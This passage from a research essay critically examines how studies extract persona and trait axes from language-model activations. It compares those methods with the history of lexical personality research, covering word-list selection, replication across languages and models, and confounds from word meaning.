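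A short list of roles biases the participation ratio in the opposite direction, since a small sample exaggerates the differences between eigenvalues. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that this bias can be large and propose a corrected estimator, which they tried on brain recordings and on a language model. If the vectors were a random sample of n from a normal distribution, the bias would take a simple form:

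1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n.

With 385 traits, the correction raises the ratio only from 5.16 to 5.23. With 16 personas, the number used in the study of deceptive and honest roles, a true ratio of 5 would be measured as about 3.8.

*Through the Looking Glass* removes the noise by splitting the data. Applied to personas, this would mean building each role vector twice, once from each half of the questions, and calculating the covariance between the two sets. Noise in one half is independent of noise in the other, so on average it contributes nothing to the covariance. Researchers who have kept the individual responses could do this without running the model again.

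### Counting what comes back

Splitting the data also allows a more direct rule, which is to keep only the dimensions that reappear in fresh data. Everett proposed analysing two halves of a sample separately, comparing the scores from the two solutions, and keeping only the factors that agree. When a sample mixes different populations, Everett advised splitting it by population as well as at random. For personas, a researcher could split the questions, the roles or the models, and each split would test something different. Splitting the roles into human and non-human characters, for instance, would show whether an axis depends on non-human roles such as ghosts and swarms.

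Lu and colleagues ran this kind of test on three models, though they used the same lists of roles and traits for all of them. For roles, only PC1 clearly recurred in all three models. For traits, each of the first three components correlated at 0.70 or higher between every pair of models. These components ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive, from analytical to intuitive, and from accessible to erudite. The count depends on the cut-off, however. Lu and colleagues gave a component the same name in two models only if the correlation was at least 0.85, and by that standard none of the three trait components is common to all the models.

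Matching components one at a time can also undercount the dimensions two models share if the models mix components of similar variance differently, as Qwen and Llama may do with PC3. Comparing whole subspaces of increasing dimension would avoid this problem and make it possible to count the shared dimensions without first deciding how to rotate the axes.

### Three, five, six or thirty human factors

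Psychologists have far more data on replication, and they still disagree about the number of dimensions. The Big Five gained acceptance when studies in English, German and Dutch converged on it. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues tested the Big Five against 14 sets of trait words in *Only Three Factors of Personality Description Are Fully Replicable Across Languages* (2010). They extracted one factor from each set, then two, and so on up to six, which gave 294 factors. They then compared the sets in all 91 pairs, using the words the two sets shared.

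Before each comparison, they rotated one solution to match the other as closely as possible, then measured agreement by congruence, the cosine between two columns of loadings. On average, solutions with three factors replicated, but those with four, five or six did not. Because the rotation favoured agreement, these failures are stronger evidence against the larger solutions.

An earlier study of six European sets of trait words, described in *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005), helps explain the failure. Conscientiousness held up well, but emotional stability and intellect (roughly, openness) often failed to appear in coherent form, and extraversion and agreeableness often split in two. The splitting may result from requiring five factors. If an analysis finds only three strong factors, it will divide them to reach five.

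Supporters of six factors can point to a 2004 comparison of seven languages that led to HEXACO. They can also reasonably object that a factor could fail to replicate across languages because too few of its words were matched. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical* describes an earlier comparison by De Raad and colleagues of six-factor solutions from 13 studies, which found moderate agreement. Typically only about 30 per cent of the words in one study had a counterpart in another.

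Other evidence favours even fewer factors. In a review of lexical studies in 16 languages, the psychologist Gerard Saucier found that solutions with one or two factors replicated most easily, although those with more factors probably predict more.

Saucier has also argued for many narrow factors. In 2020, he and Kathryn Iurino reported that structures of 30 or more factors in English trait words were robust to changes of method. Five factors account for only about a quarter of the variance in such data, and Saucier remarked in a 2022 article that the other three quarters can't all be noise. Larger structures account for closer to half. In the same article, he argued that standard methods keep the number of factors low. Varimax rarely gives more than about a dozen meaningful factors in these data. Parallel analysis and the scree test both use the size of factors before rotation, which makes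 the first few look more dominant than they are afterwards.

### Levels of a hierarchy

Many psychologists reply that these counts need not conflict. Replication Index's *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) compares the Big Five to the five classes of vertebrates, such as mammals and birds. Counting five classes doesn't contradict counting thousands of species. Saucier expects the models with few factors to be nested within the larger ones. There is some direct evidence that one set of data can support several levels. In *high dimensionality structure in english language personality type nouns*, a study of nouns for kinds of people, solutions with 1, 13 and 32 factors were all fairly robust.

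The reply works well for "three" and "thirty", because three may be the number of broad factors that recur across languages and thirty the number that a detailed description in English requires. It works less well for "three" and "six", because De Raad and colleagues and the supporters of HEXACO are both asking how many factors recur across languages. The Big Five also isn't simply a coarser version of HEXACO, which draws the boundary between agreeableness and neuroticism differently. The comparison with biology is too simple as well, because a dog belongs to one class while patience can belong partly to agreeableness and partly to conscientiousness, and psychologists have no record of common descent against which to check their groupings.

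The first four principal components are the same whether a researcher keeps 4 or 19, so a small count and a large one can't conflict within one model, but their agreement isn't evidence of a hierarchy. Rotated factors can change whenever the researcher adds another, so whether narrow factors nest within broad ones has to be tested. For personas, a researcher could extract 3 factors and then 20 from the same vectors and see whether the 20 predict each role's position on the 3. If the hierarchy is real, the same narrow factors should also group under the same broad ones when the questions or roles change.

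Lu and colleagues' low counts describe only the roles and traits on their lists. The counts can't establish that the study captured at least the important components of persona space, though Lu and colleagues take them as a sign that it did. Saucier and Iurino's candidate structures had more factors with 1,710 adjectives than with 587, and a longer or more varied set of roles could similarly add dimensions to persona space.

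## How the choice of words and roles shapes the axes

A researcher can change PC1 just by changing how many words the list has for each trait. Suppose a model represents warmth and orderliness as two perpendicular directions, and every trait vector has length 1. The researcher enters six pairs of opposites for warmth (kind and cruel, friendly and hostile, and so on) and three for orderliness. Opposites cancel, so the mean is zero and centring changes nothing. Of the eighteen vectors, twelve lie along the warmth direction and six along the orderliness direction, so PC1 is warmth, with 12/18, or 67 per cent, of the variance. With three pairs for warmth and six for orderliness, PC1 is orderliness, although the model is the same.

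If the traits are related, the list affects the direction of PC1 as well as the order of the components. The last column of the table shows the case where the two traits lie 60 degrees apart.

| Pairs for warmth | Pairs for orderliness | PC1 if the traits are perpendicular | PC1 if they are 60 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | warmth, 67% | 15° from warmth, 79% |
| 5 | 5 | no unique PC1 | halfway between them, 75% |
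| 3 | 6 | orderliness, 67% | 15° from orderliness, 79% |

The plane is the same in every row, so the choice of words undermines claims about axes more than claims about subspaces. A claim about a subspace fails only when the word list leaves out a trait.

A component's variance grows with the square of the vectors' length as well as with the number of words. If the vectors for the three orderliness pairs were 1.5 times as long as the warmth vectors, they would contribute 6 × 2.25 = 13.5 to the total, against 12 for warmth, and orderliness would be PC1. A component can therefore be large because the trait changes the model's activations a lot, which is a fact about the model, or just because the list has many words for the trait.

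Real lists contain a lot of duplication. In one check, Geng and colleagues linked any two of their 385 scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in either direction, then set aside every pair of scales joined by a chain of such links. This removed 15,297 of the 73,920 pairs. A little arithmetic shows that the largest group of linked scales must then have between 81 and 175 members, or at least a fifth of the list. (Scales at opposite ends of a long chain may not be close in meaning.)

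The order of their components could easily depend on such groups. PC1, which explains 36.6 per cent of the variance, separates knowledgeable from ignorant and precise from vague, while PC2, which explains 22 per cent, separates warm from cold. If each scale loaded on only one of the two components, adding about two thirds more warmth scales would make them explain equal shares of the variance.

One defence is that the number of words for an attribute is informative. Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, includes in the lexical hypothesis the idea that attributes a language covers more fully tend to be more important. On that view, warmth should account for more variance if English has more words for it. But the defence works only if the list is a fair sample of the language. Even then, it concerns what matters to English speakers,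 and a model may organise its characters differently.

### How psychologists cut their lists

Allport and Odbert sorted their words into four columns. Three held stable traits (such as daring and rebellious), temporary states (such as sad and excited), and social evaluations (such as desirable and exceptional), and the last held everything else, including words for abilities and looks. They thought social evaluations were less relevant to personality because these words describe a person's effect on others. In 1967 Warren Norman extended the collection to 18,125 words in fifteen categories, of which only 608 words counted as plain, familiar names for stable traits.

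Norman counted ability words such as "intelligent" and "creative" as traits, which Allport and Odbert had not done. Such decisions probably explain why the fifth of the Big Five is the hardest to define. German, Czech and English studies that included ability words found a clear intellect factor. Dutch, Italian and Hungarian studies included few of them, and their fifth factors centred on being critical and rebellious, on unconventionality and on integrity. The languages also differ, so word choice may not fully explain the results.

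The earlier name for this factor, Culture, also came from a decision about the word list. *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989) traces the name to Raymond Cattell, who reduced the dictionary words to 35 rating scales in the 1940s. Cattell replaced the intelligence scales with an intelligence test, which later researchers dropped. Without a direct measure of intelligence, they called the fifth factor Culture. When Peabody and Goldberg put intelligence words back, it became Intellect. Cattell had also added many terms from clinical psychology, which gave emotional stability a disproportionate share of the scales.

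In 1987 Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller again included evaluative words and words for states. They had 585 students rate themselves on 400 words from randomly chosen dictionary pages and found seven factors, roughly the Big Five plus Positive Valence (important, outstanding) and Negative Valence (evil, vicious). Spanish and Hebrew versions of the study matched this "Big Seven" only in part. Saucier suspects that the sampling method is to blame. Familiar words for people cluster on the pages for prefixes such as self- and un-, while many other pages have none, so sampling by page misses common words and picks up rare ones like "tenebrous".

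Saucier then varied the list while keeping the raters the same. The raters were 700 adults describing themselves and 201 people describing an acquaintance. Fifteen judges sorted 500 of the most familiar English words for people into dispositions, states, social evaluations and words for appearance. The Big Five appeared when Saucier analysed the dispositions, with or without the states. The wider list added two stable factors, attractiveness and one resembling Negative Valence. When Saucier extracted only three factors, they hardly changed with the list. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of words affects the smaller factors much more than the largest ones.

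The categories overlap. On average, about seven of the fifteen judges classed a standard word for agreeableness as a social evaluation, and only about four as a disposition. They were even more inclined to class words for emotional stability as states. A researcher who strictly excluded evaluations and states would therefore lose much of agreeableness and emotional stability, two of the Big Five traits.

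Honesty–humility, the sixth factor in HEXACO, emerged from larger sets of words that researchers had compiled separately in several languages. A trace of it appears in Peabody and Goldberg, whose 57 scales included three about honesty, morality and fairness. These formed a small factor of their own when judges rated how similar the words were in meaning, but joined agreeableness and conscientiousness when people described themselves or others. Three scales could hardly have produced a large factor in either case.

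In 1995 the psychologist Jack Block made word selection a central criticism of the Big Five. Different words can give different factors, and researchers had chosen the words largely by their own judgement. Saucier's experiment supports Block's view that the choice of words affects the number of factors, but not that it affects the three largest ones.

The choice of people to describe also affects the axes. Peabody and Goldberg asked 126 students to describe one peer they liked and one they did not, using the same 57 scales. Agreeableness accounted for 13 per cent of the variance among the liked peers and 11 per cent among the others, but 23 per cent when the two groups were pooled, because pooling added the difference between the groups. Adding saboteurs and narcissists to a set of tutor and counsellor personas should enlarge an axis of good and bad character in the same way.

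### Markers that bring back their own factors

Researchers can also choose words because they show a particular structure. In 1963 Norman picked 20 of Cattell's scales, the four clearest for each of five factors. Peabody and Goldberg point out that this leaves out everything between the five clusters, so later analyses of the 20 scales tend to find the same axes. Norman's selection built what the rotation debate calls simple structure into the data.

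Lewis Goldberg published a list of 100 adjectives in 1992 as markers for the Big Five. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. They used personal stories that GPT-4 had been prompted to write with specified Big Five traits. Other models were given each story, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to every adjective as a description of the story's author. The five leading components accounted for 74.3 per cent of the variance in the log-probabilities, and Suh and colleagues matched them one by one to the Big Five.

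This result is weak evidence that the models organise personality in five dimensions. Goldberg had chosen the words to show five factors, and GPT-4's instructions made the authors differ in the same five ways. Any model that understood the adjectives and stories would probably give a similar result, whatever structure it might show with other words and authors, so a different result would have been more informative.

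When Suh and colleagues used the sign of each component to guess whether an author was, say, extraverted or introverted, average accuracy ranged from 67 to 79 per cent across the nine models. A regression trained on the correct answers, using the same adjectives, reached 86 to 91 per cent. The adjectives therefore contained information about the traits that the components missed. Even on material made from the Big Five, the directions of greatest variance matched the Big Five only roughly. A stronger test would use stories written without personality instructions and an adjective list that also included words for honesty, evaluation and appearance.

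### Different lists in the same models

Lu and colleagues reran their analysis on the same three models with 240 traits instead of the 275 roles. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both lists. The table compares how well the components matched across models.

| | Roles | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | every pair of models above 0.92 | every pair above 0.81 |
| PC2 | Qwen and Llama 0.89; Gemma with either, below 0.61 | Qwen and Llama 0.86; every pair above 0.70 |
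| PC3 | Qwen and Llama 0.56; Gemma with either, near 0 | Qwen and Llama 0.91; Gemma with either, above 0.72 |

PC1 was similar in character on both lists. Its Assistant-like end had traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious in Gemma and Qwen, and diplomatic and supportive in Llama. The later components differed between the lists. In Qwen, PC2 ran from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs on the role list, but from literal and grounded to metaphorical and artistic on the trait list. PC3 contrasted caregivers with hackers on the role list, and forgiving and empathetic traits with esoteric and callous ones on the trait list.

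An axis separating collective from individual beings had little chance of appearing among the traits, because no ordinary trait word describes being a swarm. The models may also agree better on PC2 and PC3 for traits because they represent "forgiving" similarly but represent an egregore, a kind of group spirit, differently. But Lu and colleagues changed the type of vector along with the list, since only the trait vectors involve a subtraction, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the list.

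A researcher could separate the two effects by dividing the 240 traits by theme and running the same analysis on each group. Comparing a single model's role components with its trait components would also help. Both sets lie in the same activation space, so one can directly calculate the angles between them and the overlap between the subspaces spanned by, say, the first five of each.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* used a much smaller set of six personas, two in each of three planned categories, and found a different PC1 again. The behavioural personas were an assistant that refuses to answer and a frustrated one, the identity personas were an Indian assistant and one that answers only in Chinese, and the style personas used emoji and capital letters. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, PC1 reflected the behavioural constraint, PC2 cultural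 identity and PC3 style. The paper concludes that the models probably have a global structure for personas that follows these categories.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers chose the categories, and six personas can give at most five components, so replacing one persona could change an axis's direction substantially. An axis running from bohemians to engineers could not have appeared, because neither was on the list. Besides using different personas from Lu and colleagues, the study averaged activations over the prompt, including the instruction itself, rather than over the response as they did. Its axes may therefore partly reflect how the instructions were worded.

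### Traits that disappear during prompting

Some of the items on a researcher's list may be dropped before the PCA. Geng and colleagues compared three ways of prompting Qwen2.5-7B on 402 scales. They generated 150 responses for each end of a scale and kept the scale only if at least ten responses at each end expressed it strongly.

| Prompt | Scales kept, of 402 | Scales whose harmful end failed, of 54 |
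|---|---|---|
| Trait word only | 255 (63%) | 18 |
| Fictional character only | 310 (77%) | 5 |
| Character and trait word | 385 (96%) | 0 |

The 54 scales in the last column are morally loaded, meaning one end is ethically worse than the other. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, which makes the model decline to act out the harmful end even when instructed to. This explains only a small part of the loss, because prompts with the trait word alone lost 147 scales and the harmful end failed on 18 of them. Those 18 are a third of the loaded scales, compared with an overall loss of 37 per cent, so the figures don't show that loaded scales were lost more often than others. A bare trait word seems to be a weak prompt in general.

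Losing the harmful end of a scale can distort the axes, because a scale needs both ends. If a model won't act cruel, the researcher loses the whole scale from kind to cruel. Suppose a list has equal numbers of morality and orderliness scales, and a third of the morality scales fail. Morality's share of the variance falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and orderliness becomes PC1. Two models with different safety training could lose different scales from the same list, and a researcher might mistake the resulting difference in axes for a difference in how the models represent character.

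Large losses of traits are avoidable. Lu and colleagues, who used full sentences of instruction, kept all 240 traits in Qwen and Llama and 239 in Gemma. Their filter was also more lenient, since it required only a 50-point difference between scores under opposing prompts. Cruelty would pass if a model scored 50 under one prompt and 0 under the other, even though the model was only moderately cruel. The trait would then have a shorter vector and so less influence on the components.

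Adding fictional characters let Geng and colleagues keep nearly all of their scales, but it also changed the vectors. On the 220 scales kept under all three methods, the match with human ratings rose from 0.64 with trait words alone to 0.78 with characters added. The characters are a second list with its own biases. It contains 877 figures from films, books and television that visitors to a quiz website had rated.

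### Better lists and what they leave out

The most obvious remedy is to use the full list of words. Cutler and Condon could do this because they needed no raters. They put each word into a sentence about someone's personality, next to two blanks, and recorded the vectors that DeBERTa, an older language model, computed for the blanks. They compared lists of 83, 435, 1,710 and 17,913 words. The first three components were similar on every list. The fourth was also similar on the three shorter lists, but with all 17,913 words it became a mixture of the shorter lists' third and fifth components. The list of 83 words reproduced the first four components about as well as the list of 1,710, so a list's contents seem to matter more than its length.

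Computing trait vectors for the full dictionary is feasible for a current model. At 300 responses per word, the number Geng and colleagues used for each scale, 17,913 words would take about 5.4 million responses. But a full lexicon isn't neutral. Norman classed 8,402 of his 18,125 words, or 46 per cent, as ambiguous, metaphorical or obscure, and traits with more synonyms in the dictionary would still get more weight. Keeping only familiar words reintroduces a choice, but at least a reproducible one. When Saucier had students and local residents rate how familiar the words were, the two groups agreed on more than 80 per cent of the top 500.

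A full lexicon also covers only one language. Saucier and Goldberg, in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, compare studies in English and 12 other languages and find that some reproduce the Big Five better than others. The problem is worse for roles, because no dictionary lists every character a model could play. Saucier similarly notes that the possible questions for a questionnaire are practically infinite, so it is hard to call any set of them representative. Nouns for kinds of people, such as "cynic" and "jerk", are a finite set, but Saucier notes that they are largely unflattering.

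Another remedy is to group words by meaning and give each group the same weight. Peabody (1987), in *Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, sorted 571 words into categories and chose 57 scales to represent them, which Peabody and Goldberg later used. Three factors dominated when judges rated the scales for similarity of meaning, with 70 per cent of the variance, but when students in Oregon rated themselves on the same scales, the five factors were much closer in size, at 11, 10, 9, 6 and 6 per cent. Balancing the list therefore doesn't settle how large the factors are, because their size also depends on the rating task.

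Weighting by group also replaces the researcher's choice of words with a choice of groups. In the example with warmth and orderliness, one group for each trait gives equal variances and no unique PC1. If the researcher splits warmth into kindness and friendliness and weights all three groups equally, warmth is PC1 again, with 67 per cent of the variance. Researchers could use human judgements of similarity to define the groups, but this would bring human structure into a map that is supposed to describe the model.

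Resampling measures how much an axis depends on the particular words drawn. The researcher draws words at random from the list, with replacement, repeats the PCA many times, and records how much the direction of PC1 changes. If we draw nine pairs from the six for warmth and three for orderliness, orderliness becomes PC1 about 14 per cent of the time. With 60 pairs for warmth and 30 for orderliness, it almost never does, although the ratio is the same. Resampling can therefore reveal an unstable axis, but on a long list it will make a biased result look reliable.

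A harder test is to compute the axes from some of the words and measure how much of the variance among the rest they capture, compared with the best possible axes for those held-out words. Whole groups of related words should be held out together, since an axis fitted to "friendly" will easily predict "amiable". Axes computed only from warmth words would capture none of the variance in orderliness, so this test can detect a missing dimension, but only if the held-out words include some that describe it.

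None of these remedies finds a trait that has no name. People coined trait words to describe one another, and a model may vary between conversations in ways that people don't, for instance in how readily it breaks character when someone mentions its training. Lu and colleagues' role components left some of the variance in ordinary chats unexplained, and part of it could reflect traits that no list covers. To look for such traits, researchers could start many conversations on the same topic without a role prompt, remove the dimensions that the lists already supply, and then change the topic within each conversation. Any remaining difference between conversations that persisted after the change would be a candidate for an unnamed trait.

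## Structure in the model or structure in the language

A word list determines which traits can appear on a map of personas, but not which ones end up close together. Geng and colleagues compared how their 385 trait scales relate to one another in a model's activations with how they relate in people's ratings of fictional characters, and the two patterns agree well. But much of the agreement could come from the meanings of the trait words, which a model learns from text regardless of what its characters are like.

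### 77 million ratings of fictional characters

The ratings come from an online quiz in which volunteers place a character on a scale from 1 to 100 between two poles, such as cowardly and brave. The data contain 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters by about 3.4 million people. Each volunteer rates only about twenty combinations of character and scale, so Geng and colleagues averaged over raters. Each scale is then a column of averages for the 2,000 characters left after filtering, and two scales correlate if the same characters score high on both.

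On the model's side, each scale is a trait vector from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two scales correlate if their vectors point in similar directions. Both sides give a table of correlations between 385 scales. The Mantel statistic is the correlation between matching entries of the two tables, here over 73,920 pairs of scales. The pairs aren't independent, because each scale belongs to 384 of them, so Geng and colleagues tested the result by shuffling the scales in one table 10,000 times. The observed statistic was 0.765, while the shuffled values had a standard deviation of 0.004 around zero.

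| Comparison with the human table | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 385 scales | 0.765 |
| Near-synonyms left out | 0.708 |
| PC1 removed from the model's vectors | 0.614 |
| 220 scales, prompts with a character and a trait word | 0.775 |
| The same 220 scales, prompts with a trait word only | 0.635 |

Two human tables built from random halves of the raters correlate at 0.998, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the match between people and model isn't closer. The match varies by scale. The correlations of empath–psychopath with all the other scales agree at 0.92 between people and model, but those of androgynous–gendered and Coke–Pepsi hardly agree. Most of the scales with the poorest match apply to few characters or have most characters scoring near the middle.

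Geng and colleagues also compare their two leading components, knowledgeable versus ignorant and warm versus cold, to a 1968 study in which Seymour Rosenberg and two colleagues analysed people's judgements of how similar trait words are. Rosenberg's team found an intellectual and a social dimension, which psychologists now usually call competence and warmth.

The 0.765 figure doesn't support these two axes over any others. Rotating the activation space leaves the angle between any two vectors unchanged, so the model's table would be the same whichever axes we chose. The case for these axes depends on the drop in variance after PC2 and on how Geng and colleagues read the labels at the ends of each axis. A more direct test would be to extract components from the human table too and measure how closely the loadings of the 385 scales match the model's.

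### From agreement to reality

Geng and colleagues built each trait vector separately, without telling the model how the traits relate, yet the relations between the vectors were similar to those in people's ratings. Prompting a model and running a quiz are such different procedures that they are unlikely to introduce the same distortions, so the shared pattern is probably not an artifact of either. Geng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is latent in language, and they expect other systems trained on text to develop the same few axes.

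The two procedures are less separate than this argument assumes. Geng and colleagues used the quiz ratings to choose the fictional characters for their prompts, taking the five highest and the five lowest on each scale. This gave up to 3,850 places, which 877 characters filled, so each was used about four times on average. Scales that correlate in the ratings will often share characters, so their vectors will share the peculiarities of how those characters talk. This makes the model's table more like the human one. Prompts with only a trait word avoid the problem and still gave 0.635, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on shared characters.

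Both procedures also use the same trait words, and this is harder to correct for.

### Word meaning as the common source

In the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that personality traits exist largely in the minds of observers. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, set out the evidence before criticising it. In seven studies, observers had counted people's behaviours as they happened and later rated the same people from memory. People also judged how similar the words for those behaviours were in meaning. Correlations between memory ratings closely followed word similarity (0.75 on average), while correlations between counted behaviours followed it only weakly (0.26). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that when people are asked which behaviours go together, they report which words are similar in meaning. They called this the systematic distortion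 hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, the 0.765 has a simple explanation. A volunteer who rates a character as cruel also rates it as vengeful, because the words are close in meaning. For the same reason, a model told to be cruel writes much the same responses as a model told to be vengeful. The tables would then match even if cruelty and vengefulness never went together in any character. The resemblance to Rosenberg's dimensions doesn't rule this out, because those dimensions came from judgements of word similarity.

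We can work out how much word meaning would have to explain. If similarity of meaning correlates a with the human table and b with the model's, the correlation left after removing it is

(0.765 − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.75, the average that Shweder and D'Andrade reported for ratings, 0.46 remains. If both are about 0.87, almost nothing remains. Leaving out near-synonyms does not replace this calculation, because most pairs with moderately similar meanings stay in.

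Researchers can now measure similarity of meaning without human judges, using models that turn a sentence into a vector called an embedding. Yanitski and Westbury (*semanticfa*, 2026) did this for the 50 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people. Pairs of statements with similar embeddings tended to get similar answers, with a correlation of 0.46. Factors computed from the wording alone had congruences with the factors computed from people's answers that ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness.

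Embeddings did badly with opposites. Statements from the same trait that people answer in opposite ways were about as similar (0.58) as statements from different traits (0.57), presumably because opposites share a topic. Geng and colleagues subtract one pole from the other, which gives each vector a direction and might capture the opposition that embeddings miss. As a baseline, a researcher could embed the two pole words of each scale, subtract one from the other, and compare the resulting table with the human one. If that alone gave a correlation near 0.7, the 115,500 or so responses that Qwen wrote would have added little.

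Word meaning doesn't predict all the structure in people's answers. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. This is probably because these symptoms occur together without being similar in meaning. The general factor, on which every symptom loaded, was nearly identical in the answers and the wording, with a congruence of 0.97. If the same holds for personas, word meaning can most easily explain the broadest axes, which are also the ones researchers report most confidently.

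Pairs of traits that often occur together but differ in meaning, like insomnia and physical symptoms, would make a good test for a language model. Fictional geniuses, for example, are often untidy, though "brilliant" and "untidy" have little in common in meaning. If a model's vectors for such pairs overlapped about as much as people's ratings correlate, the model would have learned something about characters beyond what the words mean.

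### Replies to the objection

Romer and Revelle attribute the low correlations between counted behaviours to how observers counted them. Observers usually recorded a 1 for the category that best described what they saw and a 0 for all the others. For example, eight categories might form a circle, with "warm" next to "extraverted" and opposite "cold". If each occurs once, this method gives any two of them a correlation of −1/7, or about −0.14, however close they are in meaning. If observers instead rate each behaviour on all eight categories, from 2 for the best match down to −2 for its opposite, neighbouring categories correlate at 0.67.

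Romer and Revelle then tested both methods experimentally. When observers rated every behaviour on every category as it happened, the influence of word meaning on these first ratings fully accounted for the link between word meaning and memory. When observers only picked a category, the apparent distortion returned. This is a good defence of human ratings against the charge that memory invents the correlations. It supports the comparison with a model less, because word meaning still shapes the ratings at an earlier stage.

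The type of word may matter too. Semin and Greenslade argue in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that similarity of meaning doesn't affect ratings on verbs for behaviour, as distinct from trait adjectives. Most of the quiz's scales use adjectives, so similarity of meaning could affect their ratings. Scales that use verbs, such as "interrupts" or "apologises", would be a stricter test of whether the structure is in the model.

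Geng and colleagues' best reply is an experiment with dialogue. They collected quotations from 256 characters who did not appear in the prompts, with at least 300 words for each. They ran the lines through Qwen and correlated its average activation with each trait vector to get a profile of each character. The median correlation between this profile and people's ratings was 0.33 over all 385 scales, and 0.40 over the 195 scales on which the model and people agreed most. Over all the scales, the correlation was positive for 95 per cent of the characters. The lines contain almost no trait words, so the vectors must represent more than the trait words themselves.

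The result doesn't show that the relations between traits come from anything other than meaning, since two nearly identical vectors will give any text nearly the same score. Qwen may also have recognised famous lines and drawn on what it had read about the speaker, though the failures count somewhat against this. Aladdin's clever talk, for example, was scored as studious and disciplined, while people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. Another possibility is that most characters in the sample have similar ratings, in which case one fixed profile would fit nearly all of them. Geng and colleagues' significance test wouldn't detect this because it shuffles the names of the scales, but comparing each character's lines with other characters' ratings would detect it.

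Geng and colleagues state two limits themselves. They studied one model, and a matching geometry doesn't establish that the model uses it.

### Factors from text without characters

If word meaning alone can produce human-like factors, those factors should also appear in a model that plays no characters. Cutler and Condon had DeBERTa fill blanks beside trait words, and compared the resulting components with those from people's ratings of themselves and others on the same 435 words. The first three components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with their human counterparts. By the convention they cite, only values above 0.85 count as fair similarity, so the second and third matches are loose. Combining eight different sentences raised the figures to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

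Cutler and Condon conclude that the ratings largely reflect the meanings of the words. They don't consider this a problem, because they take the lexical hypothesis to mean that language and personality have the same structure. It is a problem for persona research, because a model that only fills in blanks can produce an axis resembling agreeableness. Finding such an axis in a chatbot's activations is therefore little evidence of how the chatbot organises its characters.

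Suh and colleagues found components for neuroticism and openness, but in stories that GPT-4 was asked to write based on Big Five traits. The contrast with Cutler and Condon's results suggests that those two dimensions came from the stories.

A third attempt found much less structure. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) sorted the embeddings of 2,818 trait adjectives into six clusters. The tightest cluster contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", which share a negative prefix as well as a negative tone. When they used the clusters to describe a million Reddit comments, one cluster contained over 83 per cent of the adjectives in most communities. Clustering the 300 statements of a personality questionnaire produced groups resembling all of the Big Five traits except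 extraversion.

This failure is weak evidence against structure in language. Clustering puts each word in exactly one group, even if its meaning belongs partly to two traits. Bouguettaya and Stuart also embedded the adjectives for the six clusters without a sentence around them and chose the number of clusters by trial and error. But their result and Cutler and Condon's show that the structure researchers find in trait language depends on the method used to extract it.

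### What varies

Raymond Cattell pictured psychological data as a box whose three sides are persons, variables and occasions. A psychologist can correlate two variables across many persons, or across many occasions in one person's life, and the two correlations can have opposite signs. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that the structure of differences between people matches the structure of change within a person only if the same process governs everyone and does not change over time.

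The same reversal can happen with language models. Suppose three models each answer under three prompts, and judges score the answers for warmth and candour.

| Model | Blunt prompt | Default prompt | Gentle prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| B | (4, 6) | (5, 5) | (6, 4) |
| C | (7, 9) | (8, 8) | (9, 7) |

Warmth and candour correlate −1 within each model but +1 across the three models' averages. A PCA of one model's answers would give an axis from warm to candid, while a PCA of the three averages would give an axis from "warm and candid" to "neither". If we pool all nine answers, the covariance is 6 from differences between models plus −0.67 from differences within them, or 5.33. The variance of each score is 6 + 0.67 = 6.67, so the pooled correlation is 0.80, which does not show the trade-off within each model.

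Persona research has used three kinds of variation. Geng and colleagues use trait vectors to compare words within one model. Lu and colleagues use role vectors to compare characters that one model plays. Other studies give questionnaires to many models and compare the models. An axis found in one kind of study needn't exist in another, so studies that find different axes don't necessarily contradict each other.

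Geng and colleagues compare two different kinds of correlation. They correlate the scales across 2,000 characters for the human table, but across the coordinates of activations for the model's table. A closer parallel would be to have Qwen play all 2,000 characters, have judges rate each performance on every scale, and correlate the scales across the characters.

Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, did something similar with self-ratings. GPT-4 wrote biographies for 310 people, with occupations in census proportions, then played each person and rated itself on 1,710 adjectives. This copies the design of a 2004 study of 310 real people that supported the HEXACO model. When Mercer and colleagues extracted six factors, three were coherent and resembled low honesty, introversion and disagreeableness. The other three had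 negative reliability. Negative values can arise from combining opposite words without reverse-scoring some of them, so those factors may be more coherent than they look. Factors resembling emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only when they extracted seven.

In a study of 2,000 generated personas, the correlations between traits changed with a second set of personas. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) earlier reported that models answering in the role of many different personas did not reproduce the human five-factor structure.

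### Models as respondents

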